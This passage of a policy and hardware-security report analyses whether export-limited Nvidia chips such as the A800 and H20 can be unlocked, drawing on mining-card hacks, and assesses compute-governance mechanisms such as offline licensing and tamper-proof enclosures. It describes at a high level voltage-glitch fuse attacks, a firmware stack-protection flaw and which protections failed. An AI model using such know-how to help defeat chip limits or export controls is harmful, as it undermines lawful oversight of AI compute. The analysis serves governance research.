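The A800 uses the same GA100 die as the CMP 170HX mining card, so the unlocking of that card is the best available evidence about the A800. In the most relevant result, Kate brought up all twelve NVLink links between two mining cards that Nvidia had sold with none working. An A800's owner would need to bring up only four more.

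The timing of the A800 also suggests that its missing links are physically present. Nvidia learned in late August 2022 that it could no longer freely sell the A100 to China, and it says the A800 went into production in the third quarter. Even if Nvidia meant its fiscal quarter, which ends in October, two months is far too short to design and manufacture a new die. Nvidia must have applied the limit to existing silicon, or to the package or board around it.

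In one respect the A800 is a better candidate than the mining card. Owners of mining cards don't know in advance how much of the switched-off memory and how many of the SMs work. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* calls buying one a hardware lottery and says 32 to 40 gigabytes of stable memory may be realistic on many boards, which is less optimistic than Kate's results. An A800's arithmetic and memory already work at the A100's level, so only the four links are in doubt, and few of those should have defects because they take up a small part of the die.

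What nobody outside Nvidia seems to know is where the A800's limit sits. There are several possibilities:

- Nvidia may have set it with fuses. Kate's attack might then work, although she has not demonstrated it on an A800.
- It may be in the signed firmware. The flaw behind the mining card's software unlock might then help, provided that the A800's firmware contains it too. Lenovo withdrew the A800 in October 2023, and the paper on the flaw appeared in June 2026, so Nvidia can't have fixed those chips at the factory in response to the paper.
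- The server board may lack the wiring for the extra links, or the chips at the other end may refuse to use them. The owner would then need different boards as well as unlocked chips.

The last possibility is less likely for A800s sold as separate cards. A removable bridge connects two of these cards, and Lenovo lists a bridge for them that it also sells for other cards of the same generation. Nvidia quotes the same 400 gigabytes per second for the link on a workstation version with 40 gigabytes of memory. The boards in these products are quite different, so if Nvidia cut the link in the same way on all of them, the limit is probably in the chip or its firmware.

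The voltage attack alone did not enable NVLink on the mining card, so it may not be enough on the A800 either. The boards of the A100 and the mining card are at least similar enough that, according to niconiconi, a water-cooling block made for one fits the other. That similarity helps someone repeating the electrical work, but it is little evidence of how an eight-chip server connects its A800s.

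A capable laboratory could probably restore the links on some A800s, but the gain may not justify the risk. The owner would be risking a working data-centre chip for 50% more link speed, whereas the owner of an 8-gigabyte mining card could get eight times the memory with software alone and risked only a cheap card.

The mining card is much weaker evidence that the H800 and H20 can be unlocked. Those two chips use a Hopper die, which starts up through a different security processor, and nobody has publicly demonstrated either of the mining card's unlocks on a Hopper die. The main similarity is that Nvidia makes versions that are cheaper or legal to export by restricting a die that can do more.

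The lack of a known way to unlock a chip also doesn't prove that its lock is strong. In May 2025, *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* said that cracking Nvidia's drivers to recover the full performance of a CMP 170HX would be technically demanding because of restrictions in the hardware. Thirteen months later, Jon Pry's paper described a way to remove most of those restrictions with software.

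### The H20's factor of four

Among the export chips, unlocking matters most for the H20. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its speed as 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion for the H100, but that figure assumes half the numbers in a matrix are zeros. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a page for users of a university computing cluster, lists the ordinary speed as half that, or 989 trillion. The H20 therefore has 15% of the H100's speed.

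Switched-off SMs can't explain a cut that large. Nvidia has never disclosed how many SMs the H20 has, but Wccftech found an entry in the database of Geekbench, a benchmark program, that lists 78. The H100 has 132 switched on, out of 144 on the die. If the H20's SMs worked at full speed, it would have 78 ÷ 132, or 59%, of the H100's speed. Something must be slowing each SM as well:

0.59 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 4

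A single benchmark entry is weak evidence for the SM count, but the count can be checked against the other published speeds. The table gives speeds in trillions of operations per second, and its last column shows how much slower each H20 SM would be than an H100 SM if the H20 has 78 SMs.

| Type of arithmetic | H100 | H20 | H20's share | Slowdown per SM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 989 | 148 | 15% | About 4 |
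| 8-bit integer, tensor cores | 1,979 | 296 | 15% | About 4 |
| 32-bit, outside the tensor cores | 67 | 44 | 66% | None |
| 64-bit, outside the tensor cores | 34 | 1 | 3% | About 20 |

The slowdown affects the arithmetic that AI uses and the 64-bit arithmetic that simulations use, but not ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, as one would expect from deliberate limits. The 32-bit figure doesn't fit perfectly, because to reach 44 trillion operations per second with 78 SMs, the H20 would have to run at 2.2 billion cycles per second, while the H100 runs at about 1.98 billion. At the H100's clock speed, the H20 would need about 87 SMs, and its tensor arithmetic would be slowed by a factor of 4.4 instead of 4. In either case, most of the cut happens inside the SMs that are still on.

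Nvidia seems more likely to have slowed down all four tensor cores in each SM than to have switched off three of them. Switching off three would explain why the factor is so close to four, but programs spread their work over all four quarters of an SM and are written to use a tensor core in each.

Because two limits act together, an owner could gain very different amounts depending on which of them gave way.

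| What the owner removes | 16-bit speed (trillion per second) | Gain | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 148 | – | 2,370 |
| The limit on SMs, up to the H100's 132 | 250 | 1.7 times | 4,000 |
| The limit on the tensor cores | 584 | 4 times | 9,350 |
| Both | 989 | 6.7 times | 15,800 |

Lifting the limit on the tensor cores also wouldn't depend on whether the switched-off SMs work. Some of those are certain to be broken, whereas the 78 active SMs already work, and their tensor cores presumably do too. An H20 with fast tensor cores might also stay close to its existing power limit, which Wccftech gives as 400 watts. The H100 may draw up to 700 watts for its 132 SMs, and in proportion, 78 SMs at full speed would need about 414 watts. Switching on the remaining SMs as well would probably require more power and better cooling than the H20's server provides.

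So it matters a great deal where Nvidia put the limit on the tensor cores, but that is not public. The speed of the design process suggests that the limit is a setting on existing silicon. The US announced its new rules in mid-October 2023, and by 9 November Patel and colleagues had reported that Nvidia had samples of the H20 and would begin mass production within a month. Nvidia might have started earlier in anticipation, but designing a new die just to lower performance would still have been slow and expensive.

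Such a lock could be easy or hard to remove, and earlier Nvidia limits are precedents for both. On gaming cards, software on the host computer could change the half-speed setting. On the CMP 170HX, the software unlock restored the tensor cores' 16-bit speed but not their 8-bit speed, so Nvidia can evidently place two limits on the same tensor cores so that removing one leaves the other in place.

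A company could use the same program to unlock every H20 it owns if the limit were a setting that the host could rewrite, but it would have to attack each chip physically if the limit were in the fuses. IFP estimated in 2025 that China already had roughly a million H20s. As sold, those chips have the combined peak arithmetic performance of about 150,000 H100s. Removing only the tensor core limit would raise that to about 590,000.

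Unlocking an H20 would speed up training and the reading of long prompts. It would not speed up writing an answer for a single user, because that depends on memory speed. The H20 reads 4.0 trillion bytes per second from memory, 1.19 times the H100's 3.35 trillion, which accounts for IFP's finding that the H20 is about 20% faster at running models. As sold, the H20 is limited by its arithmetic speed when a job performs more than 37 operations per byte read from memory. With the tensor cores at full speed, that threshold would rise to 146, and a chip that Nvidia designed to be poor at training would be reasonably good at it.

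The H20 also shows how close to a threshold a maker can design a chip. According to arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference* (2023), one of the 2023 rule's limits, a TPP of 2,400, corresponds to 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H20 is 1.3% below that, so almost any successful unlock would put it over the limit.

### Gaming cards, other makers and missing dies

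Nvidia's gaming cards for China fall under a higher threshold, a TPP of 4,800, so their limits are mild. The RTX 4090 D, introduced at the end of 2023, has 114 SMs enabled, compared with 128 on the RTX 4090. At the RTX 4090's clock speed, its TPP is about 4,700. If the 14 disabled SMs work, switching them back on would make the card 12% faster.

Nvidia lists the RTX 5090 D with the same 170 SMs and the same memory as the RTX 5090, but quotes 2,375 trillion AI operations per second instead of 3,352 trillion. The cut must therefore act inside the SMs, as on the H20, and removing it would make AI arithmetic 41% faster. It's not clear where this limit is implemented either. The tools that unlocked gaming cards in October 2026 covered the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series, but not the RTX 50 series. A later version, the RTX 5090 D V2, has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, and software can't restore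 the missing chips.

Other makers have published less. Intel's China version of its Gaudi 2 chip has 21 network ports instead of 24, a link limit like the A800's but much milder. For the China versions of Gaudi 3, Intel halved the power limit from 900 to 450 watts and kept the memory, but it didn't explain how it reduced arithmetic performance. AMD's MI308 is a reduced MI300X, and its public specifications are too incomplete to show whether AMD switched units off or slowed them down.

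A maker can also limit a chip's performance by leaving out hardware. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) describes Nvidia's proposed B30A chip, which would reportedly have one die and four stacks of memory. The B300, Nvidia's flagship at the time, has two dies and eight stacks. The B30A would have half the B300's performance, and unlocking it could not restore the other half because the hardware would be missing.

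In August 2025 President Trump suggested that he might allow China a Blackwell chip, from the same generation as the B300, with "30% to 50%" taken off. A B300 with both dies and half its speed locked away would fit that description as well as the B30A. The two chips would have the same TPP when sold, but unlocking the B300 could later double its speed. The B30A would still be a concern for Washington, because IFP calculates that it would be more than twelve times as powerful as the H20 and that buyers could make up for the missing half by buying twice as many.

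### What DeepSeek did about the slower links

In the best-documented response to an export limit, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s without unlocking them. It arranged the work so that the chips' slow links mattered less. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and a later paper by Zhao and colleagues describe the method.

DeepSeek's H800s were in servers of eight. Within a server, NVLink could carry about 160 gigabytes per second in each direction in practice. To make up for the slower NVLink, DeepSeek gave each chip its own network connection to other servers, at 50 gigabytes per second.

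DeepSeek also gave up tensor parallelism for training, because that method depends most on NVLink. It used pipeline parallelism instead, in which each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next group. This requires far less communication.

The model's design also helped. V3 is a mixture of experts: most layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and each word fragment passes through only a few of them. The model has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each fragment. A router picks 8 of 256 experts in a layer. In DeepSeek's training setup, those experts were spread over eight servers, so in the worst case a fragment's data would have had to go to all eight. DeepSeek halved the worst-case network traffic by restricting the router to experts on at most four servers for each fragment. The data crossed the network once per server, and NVLink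 then passed it to the right chips.

Communication still took about as long as calculation. If the chips had alternated between them, they would have spent half their time waiting. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling program called DualPipe, which calculates on one batch of data while moving another:

without overlap: time = calculation + communication
with full overlap: time = the longer of the two

When computation and communication take equal time, overlapping them doubles the speed. But DualPipe, DeepSeek's method for overlapping them, has to keep two copies of the model's parameters, and DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 SMs, or 15%, for moving data.

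Some of this code uses PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language. Using PTX does not unlock the chip, since PTX is available to any programmer and does not change what the chip can do. DeepSeek also worked around a limit that export rules did not cause. It found that the H800's tensor cores keep running totals of 8-bit products to only about 14 bits of precision, which could produce errors of nearly 2% in a large multiplication. Its engineers solved this by regularly moving the totals to more precise units. Zhao and colleagues describe the weakness as a property of Hopper chips in general, so an H100 would have needed the same treatment.

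DeepSeek's own figures suggest that it would have gained little from restoring NVLink to full speed, at least for this model. In the time the network took to deliver data to a server, NVLink could pass it to an average of 3.2 experts there. Across four servers, that makes about 13 experts, and the model used only 8. So even at its reduced speed NVLink had spare capacity, and the network between servers was the bottleneck. Faster NVLink would have saved DeepSeek engineering work and might have allowed a different model design, but it would probably have shortened this run very little.

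Hobbyists found something similar on much slower links. *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, the forum thread on unlocked mining cards, compares two ways of running a 72-billion-weight model on two cards whose connection to the host carries about 1 gigabyte per second. With pipeline parallelism, the cards processed a prompt of about 4,000 word fragments at 1,084 fragments per second, compared with 420 with tensor parallelism. Tensor parallelism generated the answer 16% faster, so the better method depends on whether a job involves mostly reading prompts or writing answers.

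The number of chips DeepSeek had may have restricted it more than the links between them did. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that they deployed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints". IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was never money but bans on shipments of advanced chips.

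Chinese companies had other ways to get computing power. H800s were on sale legally for nearly seven months, according to IFP. Fortune (2023) reported that when the US announced new rules in October 2023, Nvidia was pushing to deliver some 2024 orders before they took effect. The government then made the rules effective immediately. Since then, Chinese companies have also rented chips in foreign data centres, which Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, call a path of least resistance.

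DeepSeek's method worked because a chip can keep calculating while it moves data over a slow link. The method would not make up for the H20's slow arithmetic. A company training on H20s therefore has fewer software workarounds than DeepSeek had, and more reason to look for an unlock.

### No known unlock, and the arrival of the H200

There is no known public case of anyone restoring an A800, H800 or H20. A Chinese-language search found no report of a restored A800. The claim is more tentative for the H800 and H20, because there was no systematic search for them in English or Chinese.

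The lack of public reports of unlocking is hard to interpret. The locks may be strong, or few people may have tried to break them. Unlocking an A800 or H800 would gain little, and few hobbyists would risk damaging an H20. A company that did unlock its H20s would have good reason to keep quiet, because publicity could prompt Nvidia to fix the flaw and the US government to stop further sales.

A legal alternative became available on 13 January 2026, when the US began to consider licences for the H200 case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The H200 is not a reduced chip. NVIDIA (2023) lists it with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and 141 gigabytes of memory at 4.8 trillion bytes per second. Its speed on 16-bit arithmetic is 6.7 times the H20's. Tang and Tran report an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s.

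Unlocking H20s looks much less attractive to a company that can get H200s. Removing the limit on an H20's tensor cores would add 436 trillion operations per second, or 44% of an H200's throughput, so a company with 10,000 H20s would gain as much arithmetic as 4,400 H200s provide. If it can legally order those 4,400 chips instead, it also gets more memory and normal support from Nvidia, and doesn't risk ruining the chips it has. Unlocking is then worth no more to the company than the price of those H200s.

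But many companies may not get as many chips as they want. The licensing terms cap total shipments to China at half of the equivalent US shipments, and chips must pass through a US testing laboratory, where the government collects a 25% tariff. Beijing also imposes limits. In 2025 Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20, and Tang and Tran cite reports that the regulators later approved some imports of foreign chips only if the buyer also bought a minimum number of Chinese ones.

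These import limits could increase the incentive to unlock chips, because a company that is not allowed to import more foreign chips can still get more performance from those it already owns, without using more data centre space. By the figures above, unlocking the tensor cores of a million H20s would add as much arithmetic throughput as about 440,000 H200s, nearly half the estimated maximum under the new licences.

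An owner would gain little by unlocking an H200. Like the H100, it has 132 of its die's 144 SMs enabled, so even if the other 12 all worked, enabling them would increase the SM count by only 9%.

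## What it takes for a limit to hold against the chip's owner

The owner of a limited chip controls its software and hardware, while the maker can change the chip only through updates the owner agrees to install. To hold against the owner, a limit needs several protections, each against a different kind of attack.

### What each protection stops

Every later check depends on the boot ROM. Neither the owner nor the maker can change it once the chip is made, so it should be short, and outside experts should examine it before manufacture. Even if its code is perfect, the chip may skip an instruction if someone physically disturbs it.

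The boot ROM then has to verify the firmware's signature, which keeps out edited firmware but doesn't protect against bugs in genuine firmware. The 2026 software unlock of the CMP 170HX, the mining card with the A100's die, used such a bug. The Taiwanese site KOCPC describes it as a weakness in the stack protection of the chip's security processor, which was a second defence behind the signature check. While a program does a task, it stores in memory the address where it should continue afterwards. If the program accepts more input than it has room for, the excess can overwrite this address and send the processor to an attacker's instructions. Stack protection puts a check value, called a canary, next to the address and halts the program if the value changes. *A Canary in the Crypto Mine*, a paper by Jon Pry, covers the flaw.

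A signature also shows who approved the firmware but not which product it was for. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools* describes tools that load almost any BIOS onto almost any GeForce card. On the RTX 30 and 40 generations, they worked only with BIOS files made for other cards. This is a serious gap for a company that sells the same die at several performance levels, because firmware from the unrestricted product might remove the limit. The chip therefore has to check that the firmware is meant for its product.

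Rollback protection stops a chip's owner from reinstalling old firmware that has a known flaw. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) recommends a minimum permitted version that can rise but never fall. This doesn't protect against a flaw that nobody has reported yet, and Petrie concedes that it doesn't help if the owner never installs the update that raises the minimum.

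The chip needs secure storage for records such as its identity number and the minimum firmware version. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because anyone holding the card can rewrite it. Signing the records doesn't solve the problem, because an owner can copy a genuine record and restore it later (a replay attack). A counter made of fuses resists replay because nobody can restore a blown fuse. But the counter is only as reliable as the circuits that read and write the fuses, and Kate's voltage attack defeated those circuits on the GA100 die.

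To resist attacks like Kate's, a chip can monitor its own supply voltage and clock, and reset itself if either goes out of range. Such a detector is hard to tune on a large GPU, whose power draw changes abruptly in normal use, because a setting sensitive enough to catch attacks may also interrupt legitimate jobs. Some attacks, such as those with lasers, may not disturb the supply at all.

Repeating important checks can help more than one might expect. Suppose a disturbance defeats one check with probability p, and each of k checks needs its own well-timed disturbance. Then

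expected number of attempts = 1 ÷ pᵏ

If an attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of defeating a check and takes a second, an attacker needs just under three hours on average to defeat one check, but more than three years to defeat two in the same attempt. A second check helps much less if a single disturbance can upset both, so designers try to make the timing of the checks unpredictable.

An owner can also open the package and work on the die directly. A protective enclosure can detect this and respond, usually by erasing a secret key. Erasing the key protects a customer's data, but it protects a performance limit only if the chip can't run without the key. The enclosure also has to work while the chip is unplugged, so *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists a secure power source among the components such systems need.

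A talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference (2025) demonstrated a more drastic response, in which a detonator in the heatsink destroys the GPU. The presenters considered this suitable for immediate use. Data-centre operators may disagree, because technicians sometimes have to remove heatsinks and a false alarm would destroy an expensive chip.

### Leaving the hardware out

A limit needs none of these protections if the hardware lacks the extra performance. Nvidia's proposed B30A has one die where the B300 has two, so no firmware bug could unlock the B300's full performance.

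The strength of such a limit depends on where the part is missing. An owner cannot add SMs to a finished die. Adding a memory stack would take a specialised factory, because the stack has to be attached beside the die inside the package. But if a connection is missing only from the circuit board, the owner may be able to solder it in, as with the missing lanes on the CMP 170HX's link to the host computer. Leaving links unwired is therefore a strong limit only if the wiring is missing inside the chip or its package.

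The maker has to pay for a separate design, but that cost may be modest for a popular product. If a smaller die cost $500 million to design, spreading that over the 1.3 million H20s that three Chinese companies ordered would add about $385 per chip, or 3% of the roughly $12,000 price. Each smaller die would also be cheaper to manufacture.

Time is a bigger problem. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) notes that hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture. Nvidia made the H20 by limiting an existing die, and apparently had samples within weeks of the October 2023 export rules. The rule that the A800 was built to satisfy lasted about a year, so a die designed for that rule might have reached the market after the rule had ended.

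Using a smaller die also gives the maker less flexibility. Nvidia can turn a Hopper die into whichever product customers are ordering until it sets the fuses, but a smaller die can only become the lesser product. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for H20 exports to China, which left Nvidia with stock that was hard to sell elsewhere and a charge of several billion dollars. In principle, Nvidia could still turn unfinished Hopper dies into other products, but if the H20 had had its own die, the unfinished stock would have been hard to sell too.

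### A licence that runs out

Once an owner has got past an ordinary performance limit, the chip can stay unlocked indefinitely. Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless someone regularly renews its permission. Petrie's design, which builds on earlier proposals, is a minimal version that a maker could deliver as a firmware update. It has four steps:

1. After a verified start, the chip looks in its memory for a licence, a small file signed by a regulator. It checks the signature, whether the licence is for this particular chip, whether the allowance is reasonable, and whether the licence's number is higher than any it has used before.
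2. If it finds no valid licence, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence's number and adds the licensed amount of work to its allowance.
4. While running, it subtracts the work it does. When the allowance reaches zero, it stops and looks for another licence.

The unit of work is the clock cycle, and Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ of them. At the H100's clock of about 1.98 billion cycles per second, that lasts

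10¹⁵ ÷ (1.98 × 10⁹) ≈ 505,000 seconds, or 5.8 days

A chip running continuously for five years would need about 310 such licences. Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare fuses, but guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses would need licences that last 18 days. With 30 fuses, they would have to last two months, and the regulator would have to wait that long for an uncooperative owner's chips to stop. A chip also loses the rest of its current licence when it is switched off, so restarts would use up the fuses faster.

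For a chip with no suitable storage, Petrie proposes that the chip generate a random request at each start and that the regulator sign and return it. A signed request from an earlier start won't match the new one, so the owner can't reuse it. This avoids the fuse shortage, but the owner has to contact the regulator every time the chip restarts.

Offline licensing would not detect an unlock, because the licence meter counts clock cycles and not the arithmetic done in each one. If an owner removed the limit on an H20's tensor cores, the chip would do about four times as much 16-bit arithmetic per cycle, but the meter would count the same number of cycles as before. Licensing could still help a regulator punish unlocking, because the regulator could refuse to renew the licence once an inspector discovered the unlock.

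The design relies on the chip to verify its firmware, prevent rollback, and provide storage that an attacker can't easily change. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 does all three, though the brief doesn't specify how much secure storage is free. Redundant meters, tamper-proof packaging, and attestation, in which a chip signs a report on its own state, would be useful but less important.

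Petrie concedes several weaknesses. The design is vulnerable to physical attacks unless the hardware is changed, and such attacks could also interfere with the meter. An owner might find a way to use the chip without triggering the licence check, or disable the part that halts the chip. Owners could also stockpile licences. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could create licences for any chip, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators. An employee of the chip maker could also produce firmware without the restriction. This danger is realistic, since Nvidia accidentally published a signed driver without the full mining limiter in 2021.

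Petrie estimated that a maker could develop a fairly robust version in six months and deploy it within a year. He thought it would probably be simpler than the mining limiter, since the chip wouldn't have to recognise what a program was doing. To get owners to install it on chips already sold, he proposed making future purchases or the warranty depend on the update. That could work for a company that expects to keep buying American chips, but a Chinese company with H20s it can't replace has little reason to install the update.

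### Designs that expect physical attacks

Several proposals from 2025 aim to protect the hardware better. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which could verify statements about how the chip is used and enforce rules. The owner, or a group of states voting together, could control those rules. According to the paper, early versions may have to compromise on security. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests pursuing offline licensing in parallel, since it might reduce risks sooner.

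An enclosure would make Kate's attack harder, because she had to solder to the card. But the guarantee processor would run its own firmware, and a bug in it could be as damaging as the one in Nvidia's security processor.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes distributing thousands of small security blocks throughout the chip, each controlling part of the computation, so that the limit doesn't depend on any single component. On the GA100, an attacker who defeated the fuse controller could restore memory, SMs and links together. Defeating one security block would restore very little, as long as the blocks differ enough that the same attack doesn't work on all of them. The blocks would take up little of the die, but they would complicate its layout, and a faulty one could stop legitimate work.

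O'Gara and colleagues discuss a different kind of limit, in which chips encrypt the data they exchange and block connections to more than a permitted number of other chips. This might leave each chip at full speed but prevent an owner from assembling a large training cluster. Their report, which came out of an August 2024 workshop, treats protection against well-equipped attackers, possibly including states, as an open research problem.

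These designs are behind Petrie's timetable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assesses 20 mechanisms and lists on-chip work meters, hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing among those that still need research and development.

Outside testing is also scarce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the record of hardware security features "mixed at best", and finds that makers of most high-performance chips apparently don't invite leading outside experts to attack their designs. One exception is *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), which examined a feature that protects a customer's data from whoever runs the computer. The researchers tested how the feature starts up and protects data, and reported their findings to Nvidia, but they were looking for information leaks, not for ways to restore disabled performance.

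### What the 2026 unlocks put to the test

The CMP 170HX relied on several of the protections that a licensing system would need, although it was not designed to carry licences. The table compares how those protections are assumed to work with what happened on the card.

| Assumption | Result on the CMP 170HX |
|---|---|
| Nobody can forge the maker's signature | Held, as far as is publicly known |
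| Genuine firmware has no usable bug | Failed in the software unlock |
| The chip rejects old, flawed firmware | Unclear, because nobody has reported an attempt by Nvidia to block the flawed program |
| Owners can't change protected storage | Failed in the hardware unlock |
| Physical attacks need expensive equipment | Failed, with a circuit board costing about $8 to $10 |
| Physical attacks are hard to repeat on thousands of chips | Not tried |
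| The work meter, licence check and halting mechanism resist attack | Not tried, because the card has none |
| Attestation or a tamper-proof enclosure exposes or stops the attack | Not tried |

Petrie wrote that physical attacks "might require expensive equipment". The low price of Kate's board is evidence against that, but Petrie was expressing more of a hope than a firm prediction. Leong reports that her voltage drops temporarily bypassed secure boot as well as the fuse lock, so an attacker may be able to get in even if nobody can forge the signature.

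The storage failure would be especially serious for licensing. If an owner could give many chips the same identity number, one licence would work on all of them. If the chip also let later records override earlier ones, as the GA100 apparently does for some settings, the owner might make a used licence look new. The owner would gain much less from writing to the fuses on a chip where blowing a fuse can only add restrictions.

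The October 2026 unlock of GeForce cards suggests a weakness in the halting mechanism too. The unlock changed a speed setting after the firmware had run, without modifying the firmware. If a licensing system stopped a chip by changing a similar setting, and other software could change it back, the owner would not need to attack the licence. To prevent this, the firmware would have to keep control of the setting for as long as the chip was running.

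These results come from Ampere chips and gaming cards, not from the Hopper-based H800 or H20. The newer Hopper design may not be safe either. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a maker that doesn't hire outsiders to attack its product may discover its mistakes only after selling it.

### Does a lock have to be unbreakable?

Supporters of these mechanisms can accept nearly all of this and still want them. Petrie argues that it matters most to prevent attacks that an owner can apply cheaply to thousands of chips. A hobbyist may tolerate a delicate operation on each chip, but a company may not want to do it. By this standard, the CMP 170HX's fuses did better than its software lock, which failed badly because owners could copy the tool for bypassing it.

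A breakable lock can also be useful if breaking it leaves evidence. Suppose an owner has unlocked a fraction f of a large stock of chips, and an inspector tests n of them at random. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are unlocked, an inspector who tests 59 has a 95% chance of catching the owner, provided the inspector can recognise an unlocked chip. One of Kate's cards would be easy to recognise because it has more memory than any card Nvidia sold under that name. The GeForce unlock disappears when the power goes off, so an owner warned of an inspection could restart the machines beforehand.

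Attestation could reduce the need for visits, but a chip's report about itself is trustworthy only if the owner can't control the firmware that produces it. An attacker with the privileges that the CMP 170HX's software flaw gave might be able to make an unlocked chip report that it was still limited. A separate security processor that held the signing key and measured the rest of the chip would be safer.

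Both replies depend on what happens after detection. A company that wants to keep buying American chips risks losing access to them if an inspector finds an unlocked one. If its government refuses inspections, or it expects to lose access anyway, only the technical difficulty of unlocking the chips is left to deter it.

### The dispute over built-in controls

Nvidia opposes kill switches in its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a hidden control in every chip would give hackers and hostile states a single point to attack, and would damage trust in American technology. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US government promoted in 1993. Researchers found flaws in that chip.

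The argument is strongest against a remotely operated switch, because an intruder might use it to shut down hospitals' or banks' computers. It is weaker against offline licensing such as Petrie's design, which has no remote command to steal. A thief with the regulator's key could keep chips running but not turn them off. The chips would still stop if the regulator failed to issue licences, for technical or political reasons, so customers would have reason to worry. A fixed limit like the H20's carries neither risk, and Nvidia has long built such limits for its own commercial reasons.

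China has also objected. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American calls for chips with location tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. No technical review could fully resolve China's concern about licensing, because the purpose of licensing would be to let a foreign government stop the chips. Joint control by several states might be more acceptable, but the United States would have to give up deciding alone.

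Congress is considering a more modest measure, location checks, in the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require covered exports to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections would count. Rehman argues that inspections should instead be random, since owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare.

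The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, argues that location checks would let the government approve more exports without losing track of the chips. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar case for hardware controls in general, but they warn that governments might need extremely high confidence in them before relaxing any rules.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about the account. Even if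 Foster is right, his account concerns finding a chip, which is much easier than controlling what the chip can do.

By July 2026 the Act was part of a package for the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Beijing denounced the package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and says leaders expected to release the defence bill within days (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Act was not yet law on 5 December.

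The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As these sources describe them, neither Act would require chipmakers to protect performance limits against unlocking. A company could satisfy the Chip Security Act by showing that an H20 was where it should be, even if the owner had unlocked it.

### When the signature scheme ages

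All these locks work only if attackers can't break the signature scheme while the chip is in use. The procedure for checking signatures is in the boot ROM, so the maker can't replace it after the sale. The maker may be able to revoke a stolen key and switch to a spare, but that wouldn't help if the scheme itself is weak.

The Ampere generation uses 3,072-bit RSA signatures. If someone learned to forge them, an owner could edit the firmware and give it any version number, so rollback protection would be useless. The maker could still move the licences to a stronger scheme, because the code that checks them is in the firmware, but the owner could remove that code.

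On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

The announcement does not show that anyone can forge a chip maker's signature. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common family of schemes, is affected (quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). That advice may be deliberately cautious. Until someone names the algorithms and key lengths, outsiders can't tell whether the RSA signatures on Nvidia's chips are at risk. None of the known 2026 unlocks required a forged signature, so bugs and voltage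 attacks remain the more immediate problem.

The findings do make it harder to promise that a lock will last ten years. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the episode has made the ability to change algorithms the real measure of readiness. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. These newer standards rest on different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses don't affect them. The companies can switch by updating software, but the owner of an A100 can't update its boot ROM, which is fixed by design.

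The maker of a new chip could build two unrelated signature schemes into the boot ROM and require both signatures on every piece of firmware. A forger would then have to break both schemes. But the chip would need more start-up code, which leaves more room for a mistake that nobody can correct.

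## What unlocking costs for one card and for ten thousand

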